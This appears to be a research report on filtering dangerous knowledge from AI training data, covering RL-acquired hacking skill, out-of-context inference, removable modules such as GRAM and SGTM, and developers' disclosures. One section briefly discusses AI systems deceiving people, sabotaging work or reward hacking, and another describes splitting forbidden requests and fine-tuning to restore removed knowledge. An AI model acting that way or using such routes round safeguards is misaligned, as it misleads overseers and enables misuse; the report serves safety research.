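Suppose a program reserves memory for a 100-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. To find this flaw, an attacker has to understand how programs use memory, and a programmer needs the same understanding to avoid or fix it.

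A filter could remove hacking manuals and published exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But to remove the underlying knowledge, it would have to remove much of what a model needs to write software, which is among the most valuable things these models do. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of closely intertwined capabilities, and consider it an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

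Anthropic's recent models suggest that hacking ability can grow out of general ability. In April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, partly because of its skill at hacking. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model solved every exercise in Cybench, a standard hacking test, on the first attempt. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to hack, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

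When the UK's AI Security Institute told Mythos Preview to attack vulnerable networks and gave it access to them, the model carried out attacks with several stages. The institute reports that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of both Mythos Preview and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to general capabilities, but it has not published an experiment that tests this explanation.

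Roland and colleagues filtered out text on cybersecurity and other subjects, and on average their models predicted text on those subjects less well. But predicting an article about hacking is different from breaking into a computer, and their small models are too weak to test hacking ability realistically. A better experiment would train a strong coding model without security text and have it look for flaws in real software.

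Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, according to ITPro. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the company's tests, that the model did better than its predecessor overall but about the same on hacking. This is consistent with a partly successful effort, although a single pair of models is weak evidence.

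SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 finds software flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, but is considerably worse at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. This may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports record scores on tests of coding and office work, which makes it less likely that Opus 5 is just weaker overall.

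If Anthropic's explanation is right, general coding skill brings the ability to find flaws, which is the part of hacking that defenders need most, while writing exploits depends more on specific practice. Besides relying on this difference, Anthropic blocks requests to Opus 5 for exploits and for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

### Abilities from reinforcement learning

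The practice that Anthropic withheld from Opus 5 consisted of tasks, which a text filter would not examine. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version, the change to the weights after an attempt y is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log p(y)

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the model's average score on similar tasks, and p(y) is the probability the model gave to the attempt y. ∇ log p(y) is the direction the weights would have to move to make y more likely. Attempts that score above average therefore become more likely, and those that score below average become less likely.

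During reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it writes. If it finds a new way to break into a test system, training will reinforce the method even if no document in the pretraining data describes it, so a perfect filter on that data would not prevent this. This gap in filtering may be growing, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from training after pretraining.

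Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge notes that developers can easily produce a wide variety of hacking tasks, and suspects that Mythos Preview improved suddenly mainly because of reinforcement learning on such tasks, not larger-scale pretraining. Millidge's explanation contradicts Anthropic's account, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the training tasks.

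If Millidge is right, a developer can limit a model's hacking ability by auditing its reinforcement learning tasks and leaving out the offensive ones, but if Anthropic is right, much of the ability will appear anyway as models get better at coding. Opus 5 gives each side some support, because it became good at finding flaws without offensive training but remained behind at exploiting them.

Software can score fewer tasks in biology. It can grade an exam answer or a plan, but only an experiment can show whether a laboratory procedure worked. Reinforcement learning on harmless science tasks could still improve a model's planning and troubleshooting.

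### Inferring a removed fact from the remaining data

A model may also recover a fact that a filter removed if other documents contain enough hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

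The distance from one known city places the hidden city on a circle. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third normally settles which is right. No single statement identifies the city, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to flag.

The researchers then asked the models which city each label stood for. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They gave a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data contained no questions of this kind, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

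The researchers tested four other kinds of hidden information in the same way.

| Hidden information | What the model trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | Single coin flips | The answers showed which of two coins, with 70 or 80 percent heads, a model had trained on in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| A mathematical function | Single inputs and outputs | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
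| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80 percent |
| Which two unnamed functions produced the data | Inputs and outputs from both | GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline |

In the coin test, telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence spread across more than a hundred examples.

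Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. On all five tasks, this worked less well than fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the task of identifying cities from distances. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably identified the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the puzzle when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, which suggests that more capable models are better at this kind of inference.

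The task in these experiments was easier than recovering filtered knowledge would be. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with a new label, whereas a model trained without virology might have no concept of the virus the hints pointed to. The fine-tuning data also consisted entirely of relevant examples, while hints in web text would be scattered among billions of other documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

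Much of the later work concerns behaviour rather than technical facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) discusses models trained on examples of risky choices that could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in other ways as if it lived in that century. No filter would flag a list of old bird names. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

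### A new attack on HAWK

Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing, but current models can do so for hours or days. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows that such a model can produce knowledge that was in nobody's data. The paper concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message is authentic) designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency was considering HAWK, and experts had examined it for two years.

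Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also describes the finding as a weakness in HAWK.

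No filter could have removed this attack from the training data, because nobody had discovered it. A developer that deletes only the most hazardous documents in a field therefore can't be sure that a capable model will lack the information in them.

The case is weaker evidence about filters that remove a whole field, because Mythos Preview had access to published cryptography papers and began by reviewing them extensively. Researchers had already proved that finding a certain symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK would allow an attack. The model found it using mathematical software and several copies of itself working together. A model trained without cryptography and given no papers to read would have had a much harder time.

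A model can also check an attack on HAWK more easily than an idea in biology. Mythos Preview could run its attack on a computer and see whether it recovered the key. Not every cryptographic attack can be checked this way. In the same project, the model found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but the attack was still far too slow to run. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

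In biology, a model might propose a change that makes a virus more transmissible, but a person would have to make the virus and test it. Such experiments are slow and often fail for reasons no paper mentions, and doing them well takes practical skill that a model cannot supply by reasoning. In its own assessments, which partly reflect this difference, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones.

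That is only limited reassurance, because known weapons are dangerous enough. Rediscovering a known method may also be easier than discovering a new one, because a solution is known to exist.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest also using filters to make models less likely to misbehave on their own initiative. They would remove research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people, sabotage work or earn a high score without doing the task, along with text that encourages such behaviour. They hope this would make models less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to do so.

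Some evidence suggests that descriptions of AI systems can influence a model's behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model was trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot answered in German. When the researchers later prompted the model to act as that chatbot, it answered in German. A model trained on many accounts of deceptive AI systems might similarly learn deception as part of its role.

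*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that curating pretraining data greatly affects a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, citing Tice and colleagues (2026) among other evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment of removing a tendency altogether, because the evidence of lasting removal so far concerns complex scientific knowledge.

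These views are compatible, because changing the data could weaken a tendency without eliminating it. A model can learn what lying is from novels, history and everyday conversation, so removing AI research papers would remove few of the examples. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to cheat if the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating. If deception works like toxicity, a model trained without examples of it may be worse at recognising it, which would be a drawback in a model that monitors other models.

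### Why removal can still raise the cost

Roland and colleagues argue that filtering remains useful even if a model can work out the missing knowledge from material in its prompt. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might have to give the model a huge amount of virology text. The provider of a closed model could notice this and stop the user before the model reached a dangerous answer. Processing millions of extra tokens would also cost more than asking a model that already had the knowledge.

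The HAWK attack illustrates how much more effort it can take to discover an attack with a model than to retrieve one from its training data. If the attack had been in the training data, a user might have obtained it with one question. Discovering it took 60 hours, about $100,000 and an operator with a background in theoretical computer science. Few people who misuse chatbots have such resources, though discovering attacks will probably require fewer resources as models improve.

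The effects of filtering should also last longer in weaker models, which are worse at reconstructing the missing knowledge. Open-weight models are weaker for now, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are less than a year behind the best closed models, so this advantage may be brief.

The effect of filtering also depends on what the user knows. An expert can spot a mistake in a procedure that a model has worked out, while a novice may spend months on one that cannot work. In hacking, the model can often test and correct its own work, so removing text about exploits hinders a novice much less.

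## What can a developer do with the data an audit flags?

A developer's options depend largely on when the audit happens. Before training, the developer can delete dangerous documents or control which part of the model learns from them. After training, the developer can only suppress what the model has learned, restrict who uses it, or pay for another training run.

### Before, during and after training

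Acting on a finding takes the fewest resources before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed to train their models. The developer can also still change the network's design, which matters because some alternatives to deleting the data require reserving part of the network from the start.

If the audit finds something halfway through training, the developer can filter the remaining data, but the model has already learned from the data used so far. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, waiting until 40 percent of training was over made one form of filtering about ten times less effective. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so they can sometimes return to a copy from before the dangerous documents appeared. This works best when the documents belong to a specialised dataset that enters training late. In O'Brien and colleagues'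 models, annealing, the final stage of training, used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so repeating it would have taken about 9 percent of the compute for a full run. If the documents are scattered through the web text, every saved copy but the earliest has learned from some of them.

A company that has spent $100 million on a training run will be reluctant to repeat it because of a few thousand documents. It can instead add safeguards, limit access or cancel the release. If users already have access to a closed model, the company can move them back to an earlier version, and the UK government suggests rehearsing this so that it works quickly in an emergency. A company can't do this once it has published a model's weights. The labels from an audit done after training are still useful for the next model.

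### How findings guide later decisions

The UK government wants companies to assess a model's risks before developing it and again before releasing it, because someone could steal a dangerous model that was never meant for release. Before development there is no model to test, so a data audit is some of the most direct evidence available. The government also wants companies to decide in advance which results would trigger which safeguards, and to set the triggers cautiously.

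The assessment can guide the choice of filter threshold. The formula given earlier sets the threshold at B/(B + H), where B is the loss from removing a harmless document and H is the harm from keeping a dangerous one. If H is 94 times B, the threshold is about 1 percent. If the model will be closed and the developer expects its other safeguards to prevent nine tenths of that harm, H falls to 9.4 times B and the threshold rises to about 10 percent, so the developer can keep many more borderline documents. A developer that plans to publish the weights can't count on those safeguards and should keep the stricter threshold.

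A developer can also use flagged documents to test the finished model. One test is to keep some of them out of all training and measure how well the model predicts them. If a filtered model does nearly as well as an unfiltered one, either the filter missed a lot or the model learned the subject from other text. The developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on flagged documents to see how quickly it learns the missing ability.

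The government recommends a new assessment whenever a company substantially fine-tunes a model or connects it to tools. This is particularly important for a filtered model, because a search tool can retrieve text that the filter removed.

### Training refusals and classifiers

To teach refusals, a developer can write questions that the flagged documents would answer, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The examples should not include the real answers, since training on those would teach the model what the filter was meant to remove. The developer also needs harmless questions on nearby subjects, paired with ordinary answers, or the model may learn to refuse the whole field. The experiments on refusals suggested that a model that hasn't learned the subject has trouble learning to tell the harmful questions from the harmless ones, so deleting the data can make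 refusal training less precise.

Classifiers that screen conversations also need examples of both kinds. An audit can supply borderline documents that specialists have already judged, which are otherwise expensive to get. But the developer would first have to turn the documents into realistic questions and answers, because people don't talk to a chatbot in the style of a journal article.

Better examples cannot settle every case. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into a series of such questions. A classifier that has only the text cannot reliably tell these users apart.

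### Confining knowledge to part of the network

A developer can also train on the flagged documents but arrange for the knowledge to collect in a part of the network that is easy to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. In ordinary training, every batch of text can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts which weights can change. In a simplified form, the update to a weight w is

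w ← w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and m is a mask. For flagged text, m is 1 in the reserved part of the network and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still helps predict the text, but only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer deletes that part.

A developer who can label dangerous text could just delete it, so the case for routing depends on what happens to text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed one word, "California", to one number in the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, what the model learns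 from similar text seems to end up there too.

The researchers also used routing to remove a subject from a small model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about 20 percent of the total. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering did, because filtering left the unlabelled forest stories in the training data.

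### SGTM and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original method blocked the gradient at certain points as it passed back through the network, which also changed the updates to other weights. SGTM computes every update normally, then discards updates from flagged text to weights outside the reserved part. In the paper's tests, SGTM did less damage to other knowledge than the original method. It divides the training data into three groups.

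| Text | Weights that help predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Only the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |

Training the model on harmless text without its reserved part prepares it to work after that part is removed. The unlabelled group is useful because classifiers give uncertain results for many documents. A filter has to keep or remove each of these, while a developer using SGTM can leave them unlabelled.

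To measure how much knowledge escapes from the reserved part, Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They then compared each model with ordinary models trained on all the English text and known amounts of Spanish, and calculated

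leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one case, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent. By this definition, a filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 percent. The largest model's leakage stayed below 2 percent even when 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more.

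Routing also made the model worse at English. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model predicted English about as well as a model trained on filtered data did 80 percent of the way through its training. The test was also easier than a real case, because Spanish looks very different from English and the researchers chose the missing labels at random. If a real classifier missed a whole kind of document, the network might not connect those documents with the labelled examples.

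The researchers' other experiment used labels with real errors. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's topic classifier to label the articles. They compared SGTM with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM weakened the model's knowledge of biology more than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the stricter filter, though less than the narrower one. SGTM needed 5 or 6 percent more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

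SGTM was about as hard to undo as filtering. Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 350 fine-tuning steps after either SGTM or the strict filter, 325 after the narrower filter, and 50 after an unlearning method. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two thirds of the amount in the training data. That is a much larger share than in the medical experiments where 100,000 tokens undid a filter. One probable reason is that this fine-tuning text came from the same encyclopedia as the training data, so the model had no new style to learn.

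### GRAM and its removable modules

SGTM gives the developer two versions of a model, one with the reserved part and one without. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic among others, published a method that handles several subjects separately. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In every layer, they add a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of these parts of a layer for an input x is

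output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

The core is always on, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and every batch updates it. Only some of those batches, half in the main experiment, also update the shared weights. During some of the training on general text, the researchers also turned on a random module so that the model would work well with modules on or off.

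The model in that experiment had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. The four modules can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations, and producing a model for each by filtering the data would take sixteen training runs.

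The researchers compared five of the combinations (one with every module off and four with a single module on) with five models trained on filtered data. GRAM did about as well as filtering at keeping the wanted subjects, removing the others, and withstanding a short fine-tuning attack. It took about as much computation as training one ordinary model. Turning on all four modules together did not make the model worse at virology, although it had never trained with all four on.

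A simpler method did equally well in the main comparison. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This suits a developer that has already trained a filtered model, because the developer doesn't need to plan the adapters in advance. But turning on several adapters at once made the model worse at every subject.

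GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data and treated unlabelled text as general text when filtering or training adapters. They then measured how well each model predicted a subject by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the subject equally well. For the subjects that the model was supposed to forget, the ratio was 0.85 with either filtering or adapters and 0.60 with GRAM.

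With a ratio of 0.60, the model still predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. Some of this is general skill with language rather than knowledge of the subject. In a test on children's stories with complete labels, removing a topic by ordinary filtering left a ratio of 0.65 in one case. The missing labels were also random, and Roland and colleagues leave errors that follow a pattern to future work.

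Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal worked as well as filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but still did better on those subjects than smaller models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology with its virology module on, which they attribute to their training settings.

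Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is "not sure it ever will". The experiments measured how well models predicted text, so they don't show whether a model without its virology module would be less help with a practical task. It is also unclear whether later training a model to follow instructions would weaken the separation between its core and its modules. And if a dangerous skill depends on the same knowledge as ordinary science or programming, there may be no way to separate the two cleanly.

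### Training against the flagged text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses flagged documents to push the model away from a subject. First, a filter removes the medical documents from the training data. The model then trains normally on the rest, with updates that lower its loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text)

Here θ stands for all the weights. After every 50 of these steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction, which raises its loss on flagged text:

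θ ← θ + cη∇L(flagged text)

The constant c sets the strength of the push. Glarou and Jaggi used 5 for most of their models and 3 for the largest. They removed documents containing 20 percent of all tokens but trained against only the most clearly medical ones, which contained 5 percent. This is sensible because training against a harmless document by mistake makes the model worse at whatever the document contains, which is more damaging than just leaving it out.

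The table shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The twentyfold gain is large, but two million tokens is still a small amount of text for an attacker to collect. The side effects were modest. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on medical exam answers by 4.09 compared with an unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 1.27. On biology answers, DETER raised the loss by 0.59 and filtering alone raised it by 0.44.

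Small technical choices greatly affect the result. Training software smooths its updates using running averages of recent gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and reversed steps share these averages in their smallest model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each type of step had its own averages. Sharing also seemed to suppress medicine much more effectively, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

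DETER may suit a developer whose audit comes late. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression 60 percent of the way through training made the dangerous knowledge slightly harder to restore than starting at the beginning, although it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. But those models had trained on filtered data throughout, whereas a developer that discovers the problem late will usually have already trained on the dangerous text. Glarou and Jaggi tested suppression without filtering only in their smallest model, where it helped, but combining it with filtering worked much better. They suspect that a larger model could keep the knowledge despite the suppression.

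### The attempt to teach false biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the flagged knowledge with false information. They reasoned that a model that has learned wrong facts might be even harder to retrain than one that never learned the facts. Anthropic researchers had reported success with a similar idea in an earlier, smaller test.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. In the subtle version, Claude changed numbers, organisms, genes and technical terms so that the text would still look plausible to a layman. In the drastic version, it kept each paper's subject but replaced the science with misplaced high-school facts about the parts of a cell. They then mixed the false papers into the annealing data.

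The false papers made the models slightly slower to learn the real material during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. They didn't help against the other attacks and sometimes made the models easier to exploit. They also often raised test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting each paper separately kept the models from forming consistent false beliefs, since one paper might give a virus one invented property and the next paper a different one. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests with incorrect instructions, but this was largely ineffective too.

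A more coherent set of falsehoods might work better, but a student or doctor who asked the model about the subject could then get a confident, false answer that someone had designed to look right. DETER doesn't invent facts, because it only makes the real text less likely. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, DETER also worked better than several methods that specified what the model should predict instead.

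### Access for trusted users

A developer can keep flagged knowledge available to some users by storing it in a removable module or a separate database. The developer then has to decide who gets access. The UK government suggests that companies consider limiting models with high potential for misuse to verified users at established businesses, non-profits and universities.

Wybitul proposes a more detailed system that sorts knowledge by risk and requires stronger credentials at each higher level. In the biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, a user who wants gene-editing protocols has to prove their identity, and a user who asks about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2. Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent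 of queries. But the requirement would mostly affect biologists, doctors and students, some of them every day.

Verification also has limits. It links people's names to sensitive questions, and some countries have no equivalent of the required certificates. A credentialed scientist who intended harm would pass. Wybitul suggests manually approving researchers who cannot get a certificate and using privacy-preserving methods to keep logs.

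Modules could make the checks harder to evade. In a design that Wybitul describes but has not tested, the model turns on its virology module whenever it needs that knowledge, which triggers a check of the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. GRAM is simpler, because the provider decides which modules are on before the conversation begins.

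A database has practical advantages over a module. The provider can connect it to an already trained filtered model, add or withdraw individual documents, and record who reads them. It can also keep the database on a separate system, so that someone who steals the model doesn't get the documents. But a filtered model may not understand what it retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer questions from a paper's abstract, but the researchers had asked for questions whose answers were in the text. A model that learned the subject in pretraining would probably help a vaccine researcher more. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on a subject later may not work as well as including it from the start.

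None of these arrangements can keep knowledge from the users of an open-weight model if the files they download contain it. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and offer the full version only on its own servers, but anyone could then try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the published version.

### Following one finding

Suppose a company has finished pretraining a model and plans to add two million scientific papers in midtraining. An audit flags 20,000 of them about how viruses adapt to new hosts. Specialists read a random 400 of these and judge 20 to be directly hazardous, 180 dual-use and 200 harmless. At that rate, the flagged set contains about 1,000 directly hazardous papers, though with a sample this small the number could be from about 600 to 1,400.

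The company first has to find out whether the model has already learned the flagged material. It searches the web text from pretraining for the same material and tests the current model with questions the specialists wrote. If the model does little better than guessing, most of the risk comes from papers it has not yet seen, and the company can remove those without repeating the pretraining.

The sample shows how many papers are hazardous but not which ones. To find them, the company trains a classifier on the specialists' judgements. It sets a low threshold, so the classifier removes 6,000 papers, most of them not hazardous. Removing all 20,000 papers would hardly affect the model's general ability, because they are only 1 percent of the collection. But it would remove much of what the model could learn about virology, and the company expects hospitals to use the model.

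The company can no longer use GRAM in the form that Roland and colleagues tested, because that version builds the modules into the network before pretraining. Instead, it has the specialists go through the 6,000 papers and put the useful dual-use ones in a database for approved laboratories, leaving out the hazardous ones. It considers training the model against the hazardous papers during midtraining, but nobody has shown that this works so late in training or in such a large model, so it tries this on a small model first.

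The company also uses the specialists' judgements to write refusal examples and train its conversation classifier. After midtraining, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on some of the removed papers. If the missing ability returns after a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, the company has good reason not to publish the weights, even if the original model did badly on the specialists' questions. It can still offer the model on its own servers, where it controls fine-tuning and access to the database. When it pretrains its next model, it will already have the labels it needs to build a virology module from the start.

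## What do frontier developers filter, and what do they disclose?

Leading companies usually publish a model card or system card with each AI model they release, describing the model's training, test results and safeguards. OpenAI has reported in such cards that it removes weapons-related text from training data, but not how much. Recent cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI describe filtering more vaguely or leave it out.

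### Filters with other purposes

Most of the filtering that developers report targets duplicates, badly written pages, personal information, pornography and images of child abuse, rather than dangerous knowledge. A good paper on how a virus adapts to human cells would pass all these filters, because it is legal, contains nothing private and is the kind of text that quality filters keep.

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The section on safety filtering of pretraining data in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers duplicates, personal information and content that is "not safe for work". Reflection AI says it will add detection tailored to individual harms in future, so it apparently had no filter for weapons knowledge when it trained Beam.

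Beam's test results are consistent with this. The text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the correct ones, so random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 at best. Beam got 52 percent right, compared with 21 percent for human experts. It tied for third among 13 open models on this test but came eighth on a test of general molecular biology. A filter that removed virology should have made Beam rank worse on the virology test than on the general one. The ranks are rough because the virology test has only 107 questions. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a very narrow weapons filter might not have lowered the score.

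### What the cards and frameworks contain

OpenAI's descriptions of its filtering have become less specific. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful content, to filter out abuse material, hateful and violent content, and CBRN information. The card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, describes filtering to maintain quality and "mitigate potential risks". The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only the reduction of personal information. What OpenAI filters may not have changed.

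OpenAI gave more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form it filled in for the EU. The model's training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, which the company filtered for quality and safety. Its methods for finding illegal content may include keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. The summary doesn't cover weapons knowledge or include figures for how much any filter removed. The form has a question about illegal content, but weapons knowledge is often legal, so a developer can answer fully without mentioning it.

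Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* is a system card for two versions of one model, which share the same weights. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, while Fable 5 is open to anyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Whatever Anthropic filtered from the training data, the model evidently kept abilities that the company thought it had to guard in other ways. Anthropic's description of its filtering methods includes deduplication and classification but does not specify what the classifiers were meant to flag. It could have been weapons text, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, or spam.

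Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives more detail about filtering for abuse than for weapons. The company removed pornographic and violent content and material that violates child-abuse laws. The card also lists "dataset filtering" and "conditional pre-training" among the safety measures. Conditional pretraining usually means labelling training text as desirable or undesirable so that the model can later produce the desirable kind, but the card doesn't explain how the company used it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally actionable CBRN information, though generally not complete enough to help an attacker significantly.

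Google's summaries for the EU have also drawn criticism for being vague. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4*, an evaluation of the summary for one of Google's open-weight models, deducted points mainly because Google gave general information where the form asks for details.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has nothing about filtering training data. To prevent misuse in biology and chemistry, xAI relies on refusal training and on input filters that block requests for restricted knowledge. Without these safeguards, Grok 4.20 got 91 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with about 40 percent for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Grok is far more capable in general and may have seen some of these public questions in training. Still, if xAI did filter its data for this material, the filter left most of the tested knowledge in place.

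The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has published little more about its later models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the training stages and data sources but describes no filters. The EU form for the same model, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), describes filtering to reduce personal information.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared the frameworks of leading developers. Its summary does not list removing training data as a safeguard at any company. The examples it gives for Meta include fine-tuning, misuse filtering and staged release. Similarly, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides measures against misuse into security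 and deployment.

The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The three Chinese companies may still filter their data, but judging by test scores, there is a limit to how much virology a filter could have removed. In Reflection AI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest virology score, 56 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as Beam.

### The gpt-oss filter

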